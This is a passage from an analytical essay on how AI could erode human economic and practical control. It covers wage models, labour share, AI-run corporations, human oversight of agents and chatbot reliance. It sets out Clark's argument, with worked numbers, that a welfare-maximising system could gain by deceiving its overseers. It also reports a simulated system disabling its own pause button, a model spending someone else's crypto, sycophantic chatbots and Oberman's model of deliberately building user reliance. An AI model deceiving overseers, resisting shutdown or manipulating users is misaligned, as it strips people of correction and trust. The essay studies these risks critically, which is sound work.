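K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and Φ (phi) is the share of tasks machines can do. One unit of capital does as much as one worker in any of those tasks. If machines can do 80% of tasks, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so workers keep their advantage only if there are more than four units of capital per worker. With less capital, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine would cost.

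The table applies the model's formulas to an economy with one worker and four units of capital.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation helps workers at first because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest, where human work is the bottleneck. Later, so few tasks are left that an extra hour of human work adds little. In a more abrupt example from Korinek and Suh, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another, total wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. So rising wages are poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

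These examples hold the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, which makes workers scarce again. Wages depend on a race between the two. Suppose some tasks will always be too complex for machines, but the share that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the long-run result depends on that percentage, a:

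- If a is below 9%, wages grow by 2a a year.
- If a is between 9% and 18%, they grow by 2 × (18% − a).
- If a is above 18%, they fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

At 1%, wages grow by 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so workers get richer while labour's share of output shrinks.

If no task is too complex for machines, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before year 20. If machines reach that point in only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates much work but leaves some tasks that are much harder to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once there is enough capital for the remaining human tasks to become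 a bottleneck again.

Land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse, because people can't produce more of them. If such fixed resources receive 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the scenario where machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than a machine. Without enough land and ore, each extra machine is less useful, so people stop building them and automation outpaces the growth in machines. But if AI also speeds up invention, it raises the returns to everything, including work.

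In the model, businesses use machines wherever doing so is profitable, and machines are equally good at every task they can do. Real businesses also have to consider mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that a company that minimises its costs will replace a person only when AI is cheaper after allowing for risk. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to process a claim. An AI system charges $2, but has a 1 in 500 chance of an error that would cost $5,000. The expected cost of using it is $12 per claim, so the clerk keeps the job. If the error rate halves, the expected cost falls to $7 and the insurer gives every claim to the AI system. So there may be little change for years and then a sudden one.

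### American workers in 2026

Labour's share of US income was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a different measure, from the Commerce Department, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share. As recently as early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share, on yet another measure, as having stayed at around 60% for over a century.

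It is hard to tell how much of the fall AI has caused. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that labor's share of US national income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was long before modern AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing jobs overseas, and more recently to automation, with AI as only a potential cause. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the latest fall at least partly to AI. But in Scheid's figures the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, so most of the decline cannot be due to the AI systems of the past year or two.

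There is also little sign yet that Americans are working less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that total hours in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.6%. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. Barr said in February, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), that the labour market was stabilising after a slowdown in the summer of 2025. These totals are hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers, though they can hide losses in particular occupations or among young people looking for a first job.

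Productivity grew at a 4.9% annual rate in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter is weak evidence, and the Bureau's first estimate for this one was only 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, barely more than the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the simulations where wages collapse permanently, output eventually grows by 18% a year.

Slightly higher pay and a smaller labour share fit more than one of Korinek and Suh's paths. In the table above, labour's share falls from 80% to 64% while the wage hardly changes, and a reader couldn't tell from those two rows that the wage is about to drop. The same pattern would appear if automation slowed down and wages kept rising.

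The income that workers have lost still goes mostly to other people, through dividends, interest and rent. Americans who own no shares have lost economic weight to Americans who do, but the figures don't show that people as a whole have lost any to AI systems. Whether people lose out when wages fall depends on who owns the machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse, because it also collects the machines' earnings.

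### Richer, with less land

Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. People owned all the capital at the start. At the end they own 30%, and the rest belongs to bodies that no person directs. People's income is then

output × (labour's share + people's share of capital × capital's share)

which is 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or 335.

| | Before | After |
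|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| People's income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| People's total income | 100 | 335 |
| People's share of all income | 100% | 33.5% |
| Price of a unit of land | 1 | 10 |
| Land people's total income could buy | 100 | 33.5 |

People have more than three times as much money as before, so if prices stay the same, they can buy over three times as much food, clothing and medicine. But if all buyers spend the same proportion of their income, people's share of spending has fallen to about a third. This is relative disempowerment, because businesses now have more reason to please the other buyers.

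People can buy only a third as much land as before, because its price has risen tenfold, which is more than their income has. A tenfold rise is a reasonable assumption when output also rises tenfold. When Korinek and Suh add land and minerals to their model, a constant share of output goes to these resources, so the rent on each hectare rises as fast as output. People would have to keep all of the economy's income to go on buying as much land as before.

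The averages also hide differences between people. Total wages have fallen from 60 to 50. If the number of workers hasn't changed, someone who lives on wages alone has a sixth less money than before and can buy only about a twelfth as much land. They might be unable to afford a home even though people are, on average, three times richer.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest another way people could become worse off in a growing economy. Businesses might focus so much on serving AI systems that they stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need, as a rural bus company might close once most passengers had cars. This seems less likely in the example, because people are spending more than ever and somebody could still make money by serving them. The danger would be greater if people's total spending fell, or if serving them used a lot of land and energy.

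Families that already own their homes don't have to buy land at the new price. They could keep their houses, or sell a garden for a large sum. The outcome therefore depends on whether people can hold on to what they own.

### The aristocrats and the industrialists

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humanity should not rely on living comfortably off its investments if AI does all the work, though some people expect that to be possible. Millidge's example is Europe's landowning aristocracy, a small group that owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Railways and factories needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to profit. But within one or two centuries they had at best a minor role, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

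Millidge thinks landowners lost their position partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. A good estate produced a steady income, but somebody who borrowed enough to buy one mill could use its profits to buy another, and eventually become richer than the estate's owner. Future growth may similarly come from assets that hardly exist today.

Owning a little of everything would only partly solve the problem, because the fastest growth tends to come from new businesses, which a fund that tracks large companies doesn't include. Many successful start-ups also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

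Even someone who owned everything at the start would struggle to collect all the gains. Feudal landlords came close, because they knew roughly what each field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. But they had no idea what a factory on the same field might earn, so they charged too little and the industrialist kept the difference. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in this way and then reinvest it.

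When an economy grows quickly, missing out on even a small part of the growth can greatly reduce people's share of it over time. Suppose people own the whole economy at first and it doubles every few years, but they receive only 80% of the growth on what they own, and AI systems receive the rest. Each time the economy doubles, people's wealth grows by a factor of 1.8, so their share falls by a tenth. After ten doublings, they are 357 times richer but own only 35% of the economy. Millidge likewise expects most people to live better than they do now while their share falls towards zero.

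The aristocracy lost its place to industrialists, who were people too, so the comparison doesn't show that humanity could lose its place to AI systems. For that to happen, the systems would have to be able to keep what they earn. Millidge sees little economic reason to build independent systems when businesses could have ones that follow instructions, but thinks independent systems might still emerge through mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

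A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* adds that the aristocracy was never a single class with a coherent interest. A duke who invested in railways could grow richer while dukes in general declined. In the same way, each investor might profit by trusting an AI-run business with more money and freedom, even if people's combined share shrank. The same commenter would find such a decline much less troubling if AI systems deserve some control over the future, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison to illustrate people and AI systems sharing power peacefully. Like Bales's point about AI systems with moral status, neither point gives people a reason to expect to keep their share.

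Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* replies to Millidge more directly, setting out an argument that existing fortunes will keep their relative size. If AI does all the work, including starting businesses, nobody can get ahead by being a better entrepreneur. Everyone will also have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return. The aristocrats would presumably have bought the mills if they had had such advisers.

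Equal returns preserve people's share of capital only if people and AI-run organizations save at the same rate, and people have to spend some of their returns to live. Suppose people own 90% of the capital and AI-run organizations own 10%, and both earn 20% a year. If people spend a quarter of their returns and the organizations reinvest everything, people's wealth grows by 15% a year and the organizations' by 20%. The organizations would own half of all capital after about 52 years.

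### Redistribution and reserved jobs

Governments could give people part of what AI earns. If the economy grows enough, even small transfers would end poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that once American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This argument is about living standards, and it assumes the money can still buy what people need. If land prices rose as fast as the billionaires' wealth, the gift would buy very little land.

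A regular tax would do more to protect people's share. If AI-run bodies gained a tenth of people's share of capital every decade, and a tax transferred a tenth of the bodies' share back over the same period, people's share would fall at first but settle at a half. If the tax returned only a twentieth, it would settle at a third. The steady decline towards zero that Millidge describes therefore assumes that people get nothing back. Millidge does expect people's political power to outlast their economic power, and welfare states to go on paying them. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might have less reason to continue.

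People's work might also remain valuable, either because some tasks are too complex for machines or because societies choose to keep them for people. Korinek and Suh call the second kind "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If machines could do everything and there were 81 units of capital for each worker, output per worker would be 82 and the wage 1, according to the formulas behind the earlier table. If the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, output per worker would fall to 50, but the wage would rise to 25. Someone with no investments would be much better off, while someone with a large share of the capital would be worse off and would have a reason to lobby against the law.

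Reserving jobs for people would raise wages only if there were enough capital. With nine or fewer units of capital per worker, reserving a tenth of tasks would leave the wage at 1, because there would still be too many workers for the reserved jobs. The law would also leave the country's output about two fifths below what it could be, which would be hard to accept if a rival was using its extra output to build weapons. So the option is available to societies rich and secure enough to give up a good deal of growth.

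### Whether AI systems could own anything

The example with 335 units of income assumed that entities that no person directs had come to own most of the capital. Current law makes this difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that many legal scholars think only human beings should have rights and duties when AI systems do harm or create benefits. The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for a status of "electronic persons" was only a recommendation. A corporation can own property, but Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

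These rules might not be much of an obstacle in practice. A human director who signs everything an AI system drafts still meets a requirement that directors be natural persons. An AI system can also control money without a legal right to it, as the OpenAI research model did when it spent tokens from another person's crypto wallet. But property without legal title is insecure, and it would be hard for a system that could not enforce a contract or sue a thief to build up a large share of the economy.

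Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to establish responsibility for what AI systems do. AI systems would run the A-corp, and it could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. When dozens of copies of several AI models cooperate on a task and something goes wrong, it can be impossible to tell which of them did it, and harder still to find a person who should pay for the damage.

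An A-corp would have a digital certificate, which its human owner would give to an AI manager. An action would count as the corporation's only if it carried the certificate. The manager could give other systems narrower permissions, for instance to order office supplies up to a certain price. If the A-corp caused harm, a court could take its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the AI systems that run it, because they will need money and computing power whatever their goals are.

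Under this proposal, every A-corp would need identifiable human owners, so people would still legally own everything. In that respect, A-corps would prevent the situation in the example. But an A-corp's managers would have a reason to keep as much money as possible inside the corporation. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to waste their resources and fail, while those that pursue their goals consistently survive. This process could also favour A-corps that reinvest their profits over those that pay generous dividends.

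If A-corps held 70% of all capital and never paid their owners anything, official statistics would still show people owning 100%. But the amount people could spend would be closer to that in the example, where they owned 30%. The gap between recorded ownership and spending power would depend on whether the owners could make the manager pay out profits, or replace it if it refused.

According to Millidge, shareholders already usually have little control over a company's managers, who know far more about the company and have a stronger interest in what happens to it. Shareholders often own parts of so many companies that they have little reason to study any closely. AI managers could work much faster than a company's owners and coordinate more easily with one another, so Millidge expects owners to lose practical control long before they lose their shares.

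## When people keep the right to decide but cannot use it

Shareholders who can't get any money out of an AI-run company may still have a legal right to replace its managers. They have formal authority but lack effective control, the practical ability to change or stop what a system does. The director of a public hospital may likewise be entitled to switch off the AI system that schedules operations, but will probably leave it on if nobody can draw up a schedule without it any more.

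### Control over AI and control over what matters

Writers on AI risk usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) asks instead whether people still control the things they care about, such as the food supply. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest, so control of the fields is not enough. Someone who wins a fair lottery doesn't control it either, because they can't win reliably.

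People can lose one of these two kinds of control and keep the other. If courts received so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges could no longer establish the facts, people would lose control of justice without any AI system gaining it. Conversely, a shopkeeper who has no say over her wholesaler's AI ordering system still controls what is on her shelves if she can buy from another wholesaler.

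The definition is broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. The definition is informative only if we specify who has lost control of what. For example, an airline whose chatbot offers a discount against company policy has lost control of one ticket price, but not of its fares in general.

To stay in control, people have to repeatedly observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever comes up. In the same way, a heating system with a powerful boiler could not keep a room warm if it measured the temperature only once a year.

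Overriding an AI system similarly requires knowledge of what is happening, time, a workable alternative and the means to enforce the decision. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day, and an official has the right to reverse any of them. If the system wrongly rejects a family's claim, she has to find out before their landlord evicts them. If she wants to suspend the system, somebody else must be able to process the claims. The computer that makes the payments must also follow her decision instead of the system's. Having more of some of these things won't make up for lacking another.

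### Checking 240 decisions a day

If the official spends two minutes on each case for eight hours, she checks 240 of the 10,000 decisions, or 2.4%. Checking all of them at this speed would take 42 officials. To do it alone, she would have to spend less than three seconds on each.

The table shows what she could learn by choosing her 240 cases at random.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Average number in her sample | Chance that her sample contains none |
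|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 24 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 100 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.24 | 78% |

If the system got a tenth of its decisions wrong, she could find out on the first day and ask for it to be fixed. Reviewing a small sample can therefore give her some control over the system's overall accuracy. It does little for individual claimants, because on average she never sees 97.6% of the wrong decisions.

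Software could help by choosing which cases she sees. If it picked the 240 most doubtful ones, and these included 80 of the day's 100 wrong decisions, she would see 80 mistakes instead of two or three. But she would depend on the software's test for what is doubtful, and might never see kinds of mistakes its designers had not thought of. Including some random cases would give her a chance of noticing them.

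### How closely people supervise AI agents

The official also has to recognise mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. The agent asked permission before running commands, and at one point the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

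A company ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which would make most people more careful.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Approving this many is not necessarily careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to pay more attention when a decision affects the whole task. Someone who reads the plan carefully and lets software check each command may have more control over the result than someone who approves 200 commands without reading them.

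Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

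Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, people let most turns finish, and the figures don't show how many of those turns they should have interrupted.

Supervision also seems to be looser for complex work. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions for the simplest tasks, 67% for complex ones and 73% overall. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they did not.

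Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring, although it is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic could only assess each action separately, and a long series of reversible changes can be hard to undo. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can check the work by running the program, but a lawyer may need as much expertise to check a contract as to write one.

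Some products make it hard for even an attentive user to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of 30 agents, but users of five of the 30 could not easily intervene until the agent had finished. Six agents showed only a summary of their reasoning, without a detailed record of the tools they had used.

There is less evidence from outside programming. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, mainly through interviews, and found that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. One investment firm, for example, planned to have AI draft client proposals and staff correct them. But the study did not measure how closely anyone supervised, so it does not show how well workers do this. The companies also began discussing agents only near the end of the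 study.

Armstrong and Shah also found that employers had a lot of choice in how they used AI. One technology company let a language model sort customers' questions but used older, rule-based software to send fixed replies, because the company couldn't predict exactly what the model would write. This let the company control what customers received without checking every message.

### When stopping a system costs too much

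People may know that a system is making mistakes and still keep using it because they have no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, while the lack of an alternative makes it harder to intervene. They therefore ask whether people could in practice reverse the decision to delegate, as well as whether they have the right to.

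Suppose the benefits system handles 10,000 claims a day and wrongly rejects 200 of them. In its first year, the office still employs the people who used to decide claims, so it can switch the system off with little disruption. Five years later those people have left, and hiring and training others would take six months. Switching the system off would now delay every claim to prevent 200 wrong rejections a day, so the director might reasonably leave it on. The office kept its legal powers but lost much of its control when its last experienced staff left.

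People can depend on something and still control it. No large city could manage without electricity for a month, but its residents can change the rules for the company that supplies it, or replace the company, without losing power. The benefits office would likewise keep a good deal of control if it could correct the system while it was running, or switch to a competitor's. It would be in much more trouble if every available system had the same fault.

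Sienicki and Sienicki describe two other limits on an off switch. Many copies of a system may be running in different organisations, so stopping one may leave the others running. Switching a system off also doesn't undo what people or other software have already done in response to its output. Neither problem makes a system impossible to control, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how common such problems are. They list what affects people's ability to intervene, but don't provide a scale for measuring that ability.

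### Whether a benevolent system would leave people in charge

In the example of the benefits office, people lose control without the system doing anything to bring this about. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a sufficiently capable system could also have a reason to weaken their control, even if its goal was human welfare. As long as people can override the system, they might do so when it is doing good. The expected cost to its goal is

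d = v × L

where v is the probability that people will override it and L is the average loss if they do. A system whose goal was human welfare could not reduce this cost by killing everyone, because that would defeat the goal. But it could mislead the few people who are able to stop it. They would still have the off switch, but would never see a reason to use it.

Suppose a system looks after 10 million people, who each have one unit of welfare, and 1,000 overseers can shut it down. There is a 1% chance that they will do so by mistake, which would lose 500,000 units. The expected loss from leaving the decision to them is therefore 5,000 units. Deceiving them might remove that risk. Even if the deception destroyed all of the overseers' own welfare, the total would fall by only 1,000 units, so a system that only added up welfare would favour deceiving them.

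According to Clark, harm to the overseers is enough to deter such a system only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal it would gain by deceiving them. Here the overseers are 0.01% of the population and the gain is 0.05% of all welfare, so the harm is not enough.

The risk of discovery could change the result. If people who discovered the deception would certainly shut the system down, at the same cost of 500,000 units, the deception would be worthwhile only if

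1,000 + p × 500,000 < 5,000

where p is the probability of discovery. So p would have to be below 0.8%. Clark accepts that the argument has no force where manipulation costs more than it gains, which makes good detection a real defence.

The argument also depends on the system ignoring the chance that its overseers will correct its mistakes. If they were just as likely to prevent a loss of 500,000 units as to cause one, leaving them in charge would cause no loss on average, and deceiving them would only do harm. A system that took its own fallibility seriously would therefore have a reason to keep its overseers well informed. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common systems without such self-doubt will be.

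The argument also depends on what counts as welfare. On Pettit's account of domination, a power that nobody can check does wrong to everyone subject to it, not only to the overseers whom the system deceives. If each of the 10 million people lost a thousandth of a unit in this way, the total loss would be 10,000 units, twice what the deception could save. Clark agrees that the argument would not apply to a goal that counted this loss for everyone, but expects training to leave the loss out of the goal, because developers tend to train systems on what they can measure.

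Even without these objections, Clark would have shown only that the system has an incentive. The system might not act on it, since, as Thorstad points out, agents do not pursue everything that is useful to them. But the system in Heitzig and Potham's simulation did act on a similar incentive when it disabled its own pause button.

If people rarely override a system, they may have good reason to trust it, or it may have misled them. Clark calls the second case capture. We can't tell the two cases apart by counting overrides. We also need to know whether people would notice and object if the system began to behave badly.

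### Restoring the ability to override

Organisations can test whether reviewers actually check an AI agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests showing reviewers harmless but incorrect proposals, which software blocks before they take effect, to see how many they catch. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If they approve everything without checking it, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy says. For agents that hand over to a person only when something goes wrong, the paper recommends measuring how long the person takes to gain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime.

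These tests show whether people have the knowledge and time to intervene, but do not give them an alternative to the system. The benefits office could keep enough staff to decide the 2,000 most urgent claims each day, and switch the system off one day every few months to check that they can cope. The director could then suspend the system without leaving the neediest families unpaid. The fallback has to be independent of whatever has failed, because if the staff use the same faulty database as the system, both may fail.

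Other proposals would measure how much people have delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, culture, policymaking and law, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). Tracking these could show a country that it is becoming dependent on AI while it still has time to respond. It would not give the country an alternative to AI or the means to enforce a decision, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open what level should prompt action.

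AI's share of decisions can be a misleading measure of how much influence people have. If an official spent three seconds approving each of 10,000 claims, the statistics might count them all as human decisions. If AI decided 9,900 routine claims and people carefully decided the 100 hardest, AI's share would be 99%, even though people might have more influence than in the first case. Better measures would be how often people's disagreement changes the result and how long an organisation could work without the AI system.

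Laws could give people the means to enforce their decisions, for instance by requiring that the payments computer follow the official's instructions. But a law that only required a person to approve every action might preserve little more than formal authority. Anthropic argues that such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that policymakers should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule, but the experiment with 1,053 testers supports its point.

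*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also holds that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This guidance is not legally binding. Following it would direct people's limited time to the decisions where it matters most, but an organisation that relaxed its checks for years might no longer have enough staff to tighten them again.

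A more useful law would require organisations to prove regularly that people can override the system. They might have to show that their reviewers catch planted errors in time, that their fallback worked in the latest drill and that the system stopped when someone told it to. Spare staff and drills cost money, so companies competing on price would be tempted to cut them unless the law required the same of their rivals. A government that depended on the same systems might be reluctant to enforce the law. The fallback would also work only while its staff could still do the job, which is hard to ensure if they spend most of their time watching a machine do it.

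## Reliance on AI advice and the loss of skill

People may also come to depend on a machine that only gives them advice, even though they are free to ignore it. Its advice can affect what they believe, want and do, even if it has no access to their money or workplace, and they may stop checking it.

### When advice disempowers someone

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might, being short of time, send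 the council a comment that the chatbot wrote, without noticing that it misstates her position.

She could still have written her own comment, so she has not lost any ability. The definition concerns how someone acts within their circumstances, however good or bad these are. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, even though his guards dominate him.

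Sharma and colleagues do not count deference alone as disempowerment. A patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends is deferring, but on their account she is disempowered only if the doctor has misled her or the treatment goes against her values. If a chatbot ran every detail of a man's life exactly as he would have wanted, they would not count him as disempowered. On Pettit's account, the chatbot would dominate him unless he could stop it.

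### What 1.5 million conversations show

A chat log rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as technical help, and a stronger model graded the potential in the rest. In a conversation with severe potential for false beliefs, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

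| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

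False beliefs usually came from the chatbot agreeing too readily with what the user already suspected, and only rarely from it making something up. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and the chatbot treated technical glitches as proof. Others asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the chatbot wrote complete messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. In most of these conversations, users had asked for a verdict or a script, and they seldom objected to what they got.

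The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These figures may be too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see dependence that built up over months. They also could not tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot, since a friend might have encouraged the same angry message.

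The figures could also be too high. In a validation test, over 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a grader that called a moderate case severe would still be within one level. Because severe cases are rare, even a few errors could greatly inflate the count. If the grader wrongly gave the top grade to 1 in 2,600 conversations, half of the severe cases of potential false belief would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise one. The company that ran the study also examined only its own chatbot.

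A low rate can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgements. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The rate of potential disempowerment in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were leaving ratings.

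Training chatbots to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So this kind of training may not reward disempowering advice much, but it doesn't discourage it either.

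### How reliance could grow

Oberman's model of an advice channel shows how a system that only talks could gain influence over time. At each exchange, the person does what the message recommends with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. An ε of 0 means that the advice has no effect, and an ε of 1 means that the system might as well be acting for itself. After each exchange, ε changes:

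new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how much the message builds reliance, for instance through flattery, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts by ignoring all the advice will follow about 63% of it after 100 such messages. If reliance also fades by 1% with each message, the share of advice they follow levels off at half.

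Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route by herself. She still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model then asks when a system that seeks its user's approval would build reliance on purpose. People who already rely on the system question it less and rate it more highly, so building reliance is an investment. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and loses 0.1 units of approval now. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which earns 0.01 units more in every later exchange. If each exchange matters 95% as much as the one before, the later gain is

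0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

with one term for each exchange still to come. The first message of a 15-exchange session has 14 exchanges after it, so the gain is 0.097 and building reliance doesn't pay. In a session of 16 exchanges, the gain is 0.102 and it does. The same system, trained in the same way, could therefore be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in slightly longer ones.

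If the relationship never ended, the system would keep building reliance until the person followed about 47% of its advice. In the example, the person would always do a hard but worthwhile task if left alone, and the system can recommend an easy, worthless one instead. Someone who follows 47% of the advice is then guaranteed only 53% of what they could have had alone. A system that gave more weight to the future, valuing each exchange at 99% of the one before, would keep building reliance until the person followed about 90% of its advice.

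Oberman's main result is that checking a system's influence before release cannot limit how much control people will eventually lose, because the system's own messages change that influence. A fixed cap on ε does limit future loss of control, and wiping the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to make people rely on it. But neither safeguard undoes what people have already done on the system's advice, such as selling a house.

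The model omits several things that matter. It assumes that people's wants never change, although a long relationship with an adviser could change them. It also assumes that people either obey a message or act as if they had never read it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Reliance in the model doesn't fall after bad advice, though that is when real people are most likely to start checking again. Nobody has measured how fast reliance grows with real assistants, so the model's numbers can be used to show that the switch is possible but not to predict when it would happen. The high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data fit the assumption that reliance increases approval, but they could have other causes.

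### Whether skills fade

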